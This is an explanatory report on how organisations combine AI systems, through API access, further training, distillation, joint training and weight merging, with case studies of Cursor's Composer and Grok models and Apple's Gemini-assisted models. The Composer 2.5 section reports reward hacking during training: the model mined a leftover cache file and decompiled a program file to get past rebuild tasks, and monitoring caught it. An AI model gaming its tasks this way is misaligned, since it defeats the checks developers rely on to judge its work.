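# Merging AI systems from different organisations: effects on capabilities, values and accountability

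## What does it mean to merge two organisations' AI systems?

Companies and journalists use the phrase "merging AI systems" loosely to mean building one AI product from the work of two or more organisations. A software company may send its customers' questions to a model that runs on another company's computers. It may also download a model that a lab has published and train it further, or train a new one with a partner. Each of these produces a combined system, meaning a product whose behaviour depends on models, data or training from at least two organisations. The upstream lab makes the model that another organisation builds on, and the product developer builds and offers the product that uses it.

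Cost is a major reason companies build on existing AI models. Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first large stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies can pay for that, so a company with a good product and many users may do better to start from an existing model.

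### One request to a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a program that writes and edits software on request. It is built around a model, and models of the same design differ in their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on published models, points out that anyone who obtains the weights can therefore reuse, modify or adapt the model.

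Different organisations can carry out different stages of a model's training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, code and other material, which gives it broad knowledge and produces a base model. Developers also use "base model" more loosely for any existing model from which they start their own training, and this looser sense is the relevant one when two organisations are involved.

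Post-training comes later and shapes how the model behaves. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or uses reinforcement learning, which lets the model attempt tasks and changes its weights according to the rewards it earns. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave honestly.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and permissions. According to *Agent harnesses*, a page in the software company Modular's handbook, the harness keeps track of the conversation, offers tools to the model, carries out approved actions, sends back the results and decides whether to call the model again or stop.

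Suppose a programmer types "the login test fails, please fix it". The harness adds the product developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends all of this text to the model. The model cannot open files itself, so it replies with a text request to open the test file. The harness checks that the programmer has allowed it to open the file, then opens it and sends the contents to the model, which proposes an edit. The harness applies the edit, runs the test and sends the result to the model. If the test still fails, the process repeats.

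The programmer sees only the product, which includes the model, the harness, the editing window, the menu of models, the price and the terms of service. GPT-5 and ChatGPT differ in the same way. GPT-5 is a model, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

Distinguishing between these parts helps when something goes wrong. If the assistant deletes a folder it should have left alone, the model proposed the deletion, but the harness carried it out. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* treats the harness as the checkpoint that should stop a model's destructive actions. If the assistant refuses to write a program that steals passwords, the refusal may come from the model's safety training or from a separate filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model.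 A user can't easily tell which, and different companies may have made the model and the filter.

The parts also affect one another. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX, trained their Grok 4.7 model to work with one particular harness. A model trained this way may lose some of its advantage in another organisation's harness, so testing the model alone can be a poor guide to how the product performs.

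### Five ways of combining

The simplest arrangement is to call another lab's model over a network. The harness sends each request to the upstream lab's computers through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs, and receives the answer the same way. The product developer can write instructions, choose tools and filter answers, but it never holds the model's weights.

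A lab that provides its model over a network can also cut off access. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor's product. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date but later extended the deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.

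Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, put OpenAI's share at five percent of the tool's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. A cutoff would have done far more damage to a product that relied on a single upstream model.

Other labs have used the same power. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to them amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's access after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked*. Customers' requests pass through the lab's computers, so the lab can in principle learn how they use its model, though a contract may limit what it keeps.

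A different approach is to train another lab's weights further. Some labs publish their weights for anyone to download, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that these open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. A product developer can take a copy, continue pretraining it on large amounts of text or code to add knowledge, and then do its own post-training. Cursor took this route for earlier versions of its coding model, Composer, which had an open-source base according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*. The base of later versions came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab.

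Once the product developer has a copy, the upstream lab has no technical means of recalling it, though it can enforce its licence if it learns of a breach. The lab also cannot see what users ask the copy to do unless the developer shares that information. Because the developer can alter the weights, it can also weaken the original safety training, by accident or on purpose.

Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. The developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. That figure applies to fine-tuning a pre-trained model, not to training one from scratch. The report adds that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, because it depends on an existing teacher,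 but it can spread abilities quickly, even from closed models.

A lab that sells network access to a model therefore also sells the outputs needed to distil it, and its main protection is its terms of service. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his company xAI, now SpaceXAI, had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI cited this as a breach of its terms when it gave notice to Cursor. Musk called the practice an industry standard, according to AI Central. Constantin reports that the December agreement includes stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's outputs, which suggests that this was one of the issues the two sides had to settle.

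In joint training, two organisations make a new model together and may contribute different things. When Cursor announced its training partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it said it was "bottlenecked by compute", and SpaceX had the computers. Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, was trained on trillions of tokens (fragments of words or code) of Cursor's data on how programmers work with AI agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. The term "upstream lab" applies only loosely here, because neither firm hands the other a finished model. The partners' agreement determines who holds the new weights and who may inspect the training records.

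Weight merging, the most literal way to combine AI systems, makes one model by doing arithmetic on the weights of two or more trained models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from an ensemble, which keeps several models running and combines their predictions. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. In the simplest version, a developer takes two copies of the same base model, one with extra training on medicine and one with extra training on law, and averages each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other.

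The shared starting point is important because further training usually changes the weights only a little, so each part of the network still does much the same job in both copies. If two labs each start from random weights, the parts of their models don't correspond in this way, and plain averaging usually ruins performance. Two rival labs are therefore unlikely to combine their flagship models by merging weights, but two companies that build on the same open-weight model could do so.

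The table shows the usual position for each method. A contract can change some of these entries.

| Way of combining | What changes hands | What the product developer can inspect and change | What the upstream lab can still see or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a model over a network | Requests go out and answers come back; the weights stay with the upstream lab | Its own instructions, harness and filters; it sees the model's answers but not its weights | Requests that pass through its computers, within the contract's limits; it can change the model or end access |
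| Further training on the weights | A copy of the weights, under a licence | The weights, the later training and the harness; often not the original training data | Nothing about use of the copy by default; it can enforce the licence but cannot recall the copy |
| Distillation | The teacher's outputs | The whole student model; nothing inside a closed teacher | Requests to a teacher on its own computers; it can close the account but cannot recall the student |
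| Joint training | Data from one firm and computing power from the other, often with staff and methods | Whatever the agreement allows, up to the full weights and training records | Whatever the agreement allows; the firm with the computers can decline to support the next training run |
| Weight merging | Copies of the weights of two or more models | All the weights, before and after the merge | Nothing about use of the copies by default; it can enforce the licence but cannot recall them |

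The details of the contract matter in cases like Apple's Siri, which Apple built with Google's Gemini, because the upstream model stays closed. A single product can also use several methods. Cursor offers OpenAI's models alongside the Grok models it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, so the organisations behind an answer can change when the user picks another model.

### What news reports mean by "merged"

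In November 2026, SpaceX folded the Cursor product into its own coding tool, Grok Build. Hunt (2026), in *Grok Build*, reported this under a headline in which Cursor "merges". SpaceX combined a brand, an interface and a harness (the software that coordinates coding agents), rather than two AI models. Its terminal tool kept its look but now runs Cursor's harness, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Customers could still choose models from Anthropic and Google, along with some open-weight ones.

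Companies can also merge without merging any models. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, which put the Grok models and the Colossus supercomputer under the same owner as a rocket business, but the change of owner did not itself alter the models' weights. Companies can combine their AI work before they merge. Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, about five weeks before Cursor (2026) announced that its acquisition was complete. The purchase reduced the range of models Cursor could offer, because it gave OpenAI grounds to withdraw its models.

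When a report about two organisations concerns the models themselves, it usually refers to network access, further training, distillation or joint training. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models while American firms accuse Chinese rivals of distillation. Weight merging is common in research and development, and Song and Zheng call it mainstream, but it typically combines variants of one base model. If an announced merger changes only ownership and branding, the models may be unchanged.

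### Abilities, values and responsibility

A developer that builds a product on another organisation's model usually hopes to keep what the model does well and add something of its own, such as skill with a particular kind of software. It is hard to tell from the finished product whether this worked, because a better score may come from the base model, the new training or the harness. Separating these effects requires testing the same model before and after the change, under the same conditions.

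Merging may also affect a model's behaviour and values, where "values" means stable patterns in what the model refuses, favours and asserts. A model shows such a pattern if it declines to write password-stealing software across many differently worded requests, keeps recommending the same company's tools when others would do, or gives the same slanted account of a political event each time somebody asks. One strange answer is not enough. This definition does not depend on whether the model has inner experience, and it lets outsiders study values by sending requests and recording the answers, without access to the weights. However, a pattern in a product's answers may come from the harness's instructions and disappear when the same model runs elsewhere.

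Responsibility for the result can be hard to assign. The upstream lab may know how it trained the model but be unable to see the product, while the product developer knows its customers but may have no access to the weights. If the coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the cause could be behaviour learned in the original training, a permission in the harness or a mismatch between the two. Finding the cause may require records from both companies, and the law or the contract may still assign responsibility to a company that had little control over it.

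## How did Cursor build its models on Moonshot's and SpaceXAI's work?

Cursor has built its models using two of the five ways of combining AI systems. It made Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 by further training weights that Moonshot AI had released. It then trained Grok models jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor published a detailed account of how it made Composer 2, so outsiders can estimate what it added to Moonshot's model. Cursor's and SpaceXAI's contributions to the Grok models are harder to separate.

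Cursor had a commercial reason to want its own model. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for programmers while also depending on their models, and both rivals sell cheap flat-rate plans. This left Cursor little freedom to set its prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has also built a model on one of Moonshot's, the later Kimi K3.

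### Choosing Kimi K2.5

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Before training it, the company compared three open-weight models from Chinese labs: DeepSeek V3.2, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the three tests Cursor used for the comparison.

One test, FreshBench, measured factual knowledge of programming. Cursor built it from cases where earlier Composer models had to read a software library's code or search the web to finish a task. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%. In another test, each model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits, because a coding assistant has to keep track of what it has already changed. The last test measured how well each model predicted Cursor's private code, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

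DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the editing and prediction tests. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5, citing its strong general performance and how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure. None of the three tests measured what a model refuses to do or how honest it is.

Cursor looked for knowledge and memory in the candidate base models. It ignored their scores on agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out a whole coding job with tools. It had found that reinforcement learning can change these abilities drastically, so the scores are poor predictors of how the finished product will perform.

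Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters (another name for weights) but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, to process each token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small component called a router selects a few of the network's many specialised parts for each token. Running the model therefore takes much less computation than its full size suggests.

### Training Composer 2

Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used most of the computing power on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then moved to passages of up to 256,000 tokens so the model could handle large projects. Finally, it briefly trained the model on example coding tasks.

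Cursor intended this stage to make the later reinforcement learning more effective, and tested that idea on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It made three versions with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave them all the same later training. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

During reinforcement learning, the model made several separate attempts at each coding problem. Cursor's system scored the results for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice.

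A common version of this method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. In a group of two, a success that scores 1 and a failure that scores 0 become +1 and −1. Two successes that score 1.00 and 0.99 because of a small difference in style also become +1 and −1. Cursor left out the division so that trivial differences would have less effect.

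Cursor also rewarded the model for good coding style and clear communication, and penalised careless tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, it noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using no tools except the terminal, and it added further rewards as such habits appeared. These rewards affect how the product behaves as well as how skilled it is, and Cursor chose them without needing Moonshot's involvement.

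Another penalty discouraged wasted effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model uses, while k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises with effort, but more and more slowly. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while three more units after the 99th add only about 0.3. The penalty therefore strongly favours quick answers to easy requests but still lets the model work at length on hard ones.

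### Practising in the product's own harness

Cursor ran this training in a separate working copy of its product's backend, where the model had the same kinds of tools it would use for customers' requests. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a full programming environment. Cursor controlled the machines' internet access to limit effects on the outside world.

The match matters because harnesses differ in their tools, the request format they expect and the errors they return. A model that was trained in a different harness may call a tool that doesn't exist in Cursor, or search a project clumsily because it has never used Cursor's search tool. Training in the same harness lets the model learn these details by trial and error. The model also learns to summarise its work usefully when a job grows too long for its working memory, because a summary that loses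 important information tends to lower the final reward.

Cursor deliberately made training differ from the product in some ways. It sometimes checked tool requests more strictly than the product does, to encourage precision, and it removed certain tools to make the model easier to steer.

A third company, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms, hosted the copies of the model that attempted tasks during training. Cursor sent Fireworks the changed weights after each training step. A full history of Composer 2 would therefore need records from Moonshot, Cursor and Fireworks.

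Training may have continued after release. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor also describes using customers' interactions with Composer as rewards and releasing an improved version several times a day, so an outside test of such a model may be out of date within hours.

### How much did Cursor add?

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for Composer 2 and the original Kimi K2.5. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. Terminal-Bench tests how well models work at a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether they can fix real problems in open-source software written in several programming languages. Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

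| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | Gain in the same harness | Gain over Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 | 25.3 | none |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

The gain on CursorBench is large partly because the test closely resembles the training. Cursor's engineers write short, vague requests that often call for big changes. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters and needs 181 changed lines. Requests in the public tests that Cursor compared are several times longer, and SWE-bench Multilingual tasks typically need no more than ten changed lines. Cursor trained Composer 2 for short, vague requests in the harness it later used for the test, whereas Kimi K2.5 had no such preparation.

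Composer 2's gain over Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on which Kimi score is the baseline. The same Kimi weights scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness and 73.0 in Moonshot's reported result, a difference of 7.9 points, which is nearly as large as Composer 2's 8.6-point gain. Much of that gain may therefore have come from training the model to work well in Cursor's harness, where the original did relatively badly.

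A Cursor customer choosing between the two models in that product would see something like the 8.6-point gain. The 0.7-point gain is better evidence of whether Composer 2 is better at fixing bugs in general, because in that comparison each model works in a setting its own developer chose. Cursor describes the two models' performance on this test as similar. The Terminal-Bench gain is large with either baseline, so familiarity with the harness probably does not explain all of it.

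Cursor also found some evidence that reinforcement learning had taught the model new solutions. If training only made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, its average score would rise, but its best result from a large group of attempts would hardly change. In Cursor's tests both measures rose during training. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new paths to a solution. This comparison starts from the model before reinforcement learning, so it does not isolate the effect of the earlier continued pretraining.

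There is less independent evidence. Synopticon Research, an unsigned website, relays test results in which Kimi K2.5 scored 19% and Composer 2 scored 76% on tasks for Next.js, a tool for building websites. It is unclear whether both models ran in the same harness. Composer 2's score rose to 95% when it received documentation, so the text a harness supplies can make a big difference even after specialised training.

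### How the base model became public

Cursor did not mention Kimi in the blog post that launched Composer 2. A developer using the name Fynn then posted on X that responses from Cursor's API contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If Cursor had renamed that identifier, outsiders would have had to infer the model's origin from its behaviour, which is much harder after extensive further training.

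Moonshot responded publicly on 20 March 2026 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and added that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have named Kimi, and Cursor's technical report later named it.

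The origin of the first Composer model had also been unclear. When Cursor launched it in October 2025, Willison noticed that the company had not said whether it trained the model from scratch. When asked directly whether the model had an open-source base, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush said that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning.

Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi as the base for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that roughly a quarter of the model came from the base, but reports disagree about what he was measuring. Particle.news describes it as a quarter of the total computation used to train the final model, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. If the figure covers pretraining only, the base's share of the total would be less than a quarter, because Cursor also used computation for reinforcement learning.

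On the first reading, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base, a ratio that can affect a company's duties under EU law. This does not mean that three quarters of Composer 2's abilities or habits came from Cursor, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts, many of which teach the model little. According to Cursor's technical report, the weight changes after each step were small enough to compress to a few gigabytes, whereas a full copy of a trillion-parameter model takes hundreds of gigabytes or more.

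Test results give a better idea of each company's contribution, which varies too much by task to express as a single percentage. Cursor's training added 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark but less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual when Moonshot's figure is the baseline.

### Composer 2.5

Cursor disclosed the base model when it released the next version, Composer 2.5. It built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and said its own additional training accounted for 85% of the total compute. If Cursor counted compute the same way both times, and Robinson's figure of a quarter referred to total compute, Cursor used nearly twice as much compute for its own training of Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

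Part of the new training addressed a weakness of reinforcement learning. A coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls, but the model receives only one reward, at the end. If it calls a tool that does not exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the reward, so the model learns little from it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that Cursor added feedback at the point of a mistake when training the model. For example, if the model tries to use an unavailable tool, the system inserts a hint into its text at that point listing the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the probabilities of the model without the hint (the student) towards those of the same model with the hint (the teacher). Cursor used this method to change coding style and communication as well as tool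 use.

Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check whether the rebuilt feature works.

These tasks led to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way its developer did not intend. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature, a description of its inputs and outputs. In another it decompiled a program file to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools. The cases show how a product developer's own training can encourage new behaviour in a model, even if the developer keeps the same upstream lab.

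Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its SWE-bench Multilingual score is 6.8 points above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, while Composer 2 was less than one point ahead. The extra training therefore seems to have improved the model's general ability to fix software, as well as its fit with Cursor's harness. However, Cursor ran these tests itself, and the two labs may have used different settings.

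CursorBench changed between the two releases, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the version in the technical report and 52.2% on a later, harder version. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the harder version, an improvement of 11 points.

### Who trained Grok 4.5?

By April 2026 Cursor had increased its use of reinforcement learning more than twentyfold from the first Composer to Composer 1.5, then added continued pretraining for Composer 2. Its partnership with SpaceX gave it the computing power to take this training further. The agreement also let SpaceX either invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

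When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. Cursor has not clearly identified it as that model, and the two companies describe their work on it differently.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes Grok 4.5 as a model "that we trained jointly with SpaceXAI" and presents the reinforcement learning as Cursor's own work. Cursor's engineers specified difficult problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built the training environments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also describes the model as trained alongside Cursor.

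SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) presents Grok 4.5 as a model from both SpaceXAI and Cursor, but describes a narrower role for Cursor in training it. According to a footnote, the model received "supplemental training" on anonymised Cursor workflow data to improve its coding and its work as an agent. The training section covers pretraining, midtraining (a targeted stage between pretraining and post-training) and post-training, but does not attribute any of these stages to Cursor's staff.

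A post by Musk supports this narrower account of how SpaceXAI used the data. He wrote that a SpaceXAI base model called V9-Medium had finished training, that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into supplementary training, and that reinforcement learning would begin within days. He did not name Grok 4.5, but the sequence he described fits that model. Cursor later used the term "supplemental training" for this stage.

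The accounts are compatible if, as seems most likely, SpaceXAI made most of the base model, Cursor supplied data for a later stage and both companies worked on the reinforcement learning. "Trained jointly" would then be accurate for the project as a whole, but Cursor would have had less influence over the base model than the phrase suggests. Cursor's "supplemental" contribution was not necessarily minor, since the company counts it in trillions of tokens.

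Cursor's customers could choose models from several labs, so its records of their work may have included other labs' outputs. Moonshot's work may also have reached Grok 4.5 indirectly. Cursor says it used its previous model, Composer 2.5, to help create the new training environments, and it had built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi. A list of the companies that formally made Grok 4.5 would not show this connection.

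Combining the companies' data also compromised CursorBench, one of Cursor's tests. An earlier snapshot of Cursor's code was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data. Because CursorBench draws on work by Cursor's engineers, the model had an advantage on it, and Cursor left the score out of its announcement. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had presented CursorBench as a way to avoid this problem, which often affects public tests. Cursor said it had removed the data for future models.

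### Grok 4.5's results

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", comparing it with Anthropic's Opus line, and said it was faster and cheaper. According to the model card, Grok 4.5 solved 29% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26%. But Grok 4.5 scored lower than Opus on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, with 64.7% against 69.2%.

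The harness again appears to affect the comparison. On the first version of DeepSWE, a test of complete software tasks, each model ran in its own provider's harness, and Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% to Opus 4.8's 55.8%. On the updated version, an outside company ran both models in the mini-swe-agent harness, and Opus led with 59.0% to Grok's 53.0%. The benchmark had also changed, so the harness may not account for the whole reversal, but we would expect this result if Grok depends more than Opus on working in familiar software.

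The larger joint model, Grok 4.5, did not outperform the specialised Composer line on every benchmark. It scored 78.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%. Cursor wanted a broader model, so it added science, research papers and other office work to the training. It kept offering Composer 2.5 as a smaller alternative.

### The purchase and later Grok models

SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor shortly after its shares began trading, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026, and SpaceX paid in shares at an implied value of $60 billion. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that the companies have since brought their product and model teams together.

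They released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. It had longer supplemental training than Grok 4.5, using engineering data and selected model-generated material on reasoning and technical subjects. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, Cursor then had Grok 4.5 produce worked examples in several harnesses and subjects for the next stage of training, and used other model-based checks to filter out bad ones. This is a form of distillation, and it can pass on the older model's habits along with its skills unless the checks catch those habits.

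Grok 4.7 followed the purchase. Cursor says it again trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, this time using a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6, and 37.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 20.3%.

Those comparisons used a higher effort setting for Grok 4.7 than for Grok 4.6, so some of the gain may come from the newer model working longer on each task. On DeepSWE, where both models ran at high effort, the score rose from 65.2% to 71.0%. But Grok 4.7 had both a larger base model and longer training, and the published scores cannot separate their effects.

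SpaceX now owned the Grok base models, Cursor's data and the harness, so a fault in Grok should be easier to trace than when two companies held the records. This advantage doesn't extend to Composer 2.5, because its base model came from Moonshot.

On 10 November, Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining and was going through reinforcement learning, with a limited release planned for that week. He credited engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, with helping to build the new training software, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

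## How does a product use another lab's model that stays closed?

Some labs never publish the weights of their best models, but other companies can still build products with them. Apple used Gemini, Google's family of closed models, to help build new models of its own, which now power Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's devices. Outsiders can't download the version of Gemini behind Siri and compare it with Apple's models, as they can with Kimi K2.5 and the Composer models that Cursor built on it, so most of the evidence comes from what the companies have said.

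In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to produce Apple models "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". TidBITS's *Apple Turns to Google’s Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence* reproduces their joint statement, which gives no price. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg suggested that Apple would pay roughly $1 billion.

### Apple's five models

On 8 June Apple (2026) introduced a new generation of Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its devices. It uses five models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the user's device and three on servers.

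| Model | Main uses | Where it runs | What Apple has said about Gemini's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | General text tasks | The user's device | Apple refined it using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Expressive voices, dictation | Apple's most capable devices | Apple refined it using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Most text and image-understanding requests sent to a server | Servers with Apple's own chips | Apple refined it using Gemini's outputs |
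| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Making and editing images | Servers with Apple's own chips | Apple refined it using Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning, multi-step tasks with tools | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Its quality is similar to that of Google's best Gemini models |

The last column draws on a talk Apple executives gave to journalists after the announcement. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, who said that Apple had trained the first four models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and that they were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". He did not use that phrase for AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

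Refining a model in this way is distillation, and here the upstream lab agreed to it. For example, Apple might give Gemini a long email, ask for a two-sentence summary, and then train its own smaller model to write a similar one. The outputs could also have been Gemini's scores or comparisons of answers from Apple's models. Apple has not said which kind of output it used.

Distillation also makes Apple less dependent on Google. The four refined models run on Apple's hardware, so Google does not need to receive users' requests and cannot switch the models off. But Apple would need further help from Google or another lab if it wanted a newer teacher for the next generation.

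### How much of Gemini remains?

Apple may also have started from Gemini's weights. It says all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but does not identify that foundation. If the foundation was a Gemini model, Apple trained Google's weights further and then distilled from Gemini. If Apple trained the foundation from scratch, Gemini may have contributed mostly outputs to the first four models. The phrase "based on Google's Gemini models" in the January statement fits the first possibility better, while Subramanya's description fits the second.

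The models' structure is some evidence that they are more than lightly edited copies of Gemini. AFM 3 Cloud extends a design that Apple had already used in its previous generation's server model, described in the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

AFM 3 Core Advanced uses another technique from Apple's researchers. Its 20 billion parameters are too many to fit comfortably in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in slower flash storage. For each request, the model selects 1 to 4 billion parameters to load. Kimi K2.5 makes a new selection for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model makes one selection for the prompt and updates it only occasionally. A developer cannot copy weights directly into a different design because they would not fit its structure. Apple could still have converted some of them, so this evidence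 doesn't settle the question.

Journalists have interpreted the same statements differently. MacRumors concludes that Google's contribution was distillation, and MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* likewise treats the server models as Apple's own. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* cites a Macworld analysis that describes four of the models as customised versions of Gemini and the fifth as essentially Google's standard model.

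Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, contradicted part of the Macworld analysis when he said that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers. AFM 3 Cloud Pro could still be closely related to one of those models but customised by Google and Apple. Wccftech's *Google Creates A Privacy Conundrum* reported that Apple planned to use a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, but Apple has not confirmed that figure or linked it to AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

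Apple's published test results don't show how much Gemini helped. Its human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 server model's answer on 8.7%. But Apple had also refined the model's design and greatly expanded its pretraining, and Apple gave no result for a version trained without Gemini's outputs. Overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10% higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud. Apple published no figures alongside these results to support Subramanya's comparison with Gemini.

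### Where requests go

The confusion about hosting comes largely from the name Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for AI requests too demanding for a phone. At its launch in 2024, the system ran entirely on Apple's servers. The January statement said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. Many readers took this to mean that no request would reach a Google data centre.

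In June Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, which rents out Google's computers. AFM 3 Cloud Pro therefore runs on Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres. Willison (2026) wrote that Apple could run the Gemini-derived model on its own Private Cloud Compute, then added a correction after reading Apple's security documentation.

Reports also disagree about the chips. Wccftech relayed Gurman's claim that a Siri chatbot would run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Apple says that it used TPUs for pretraining but that AFM 3 Cloud Pro answers requests on NVIDIA chips, and NVIDIA confirms this. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple still runs its own servers alongside the Google ones, and that the companies have not said which Google Cloud regions they use.

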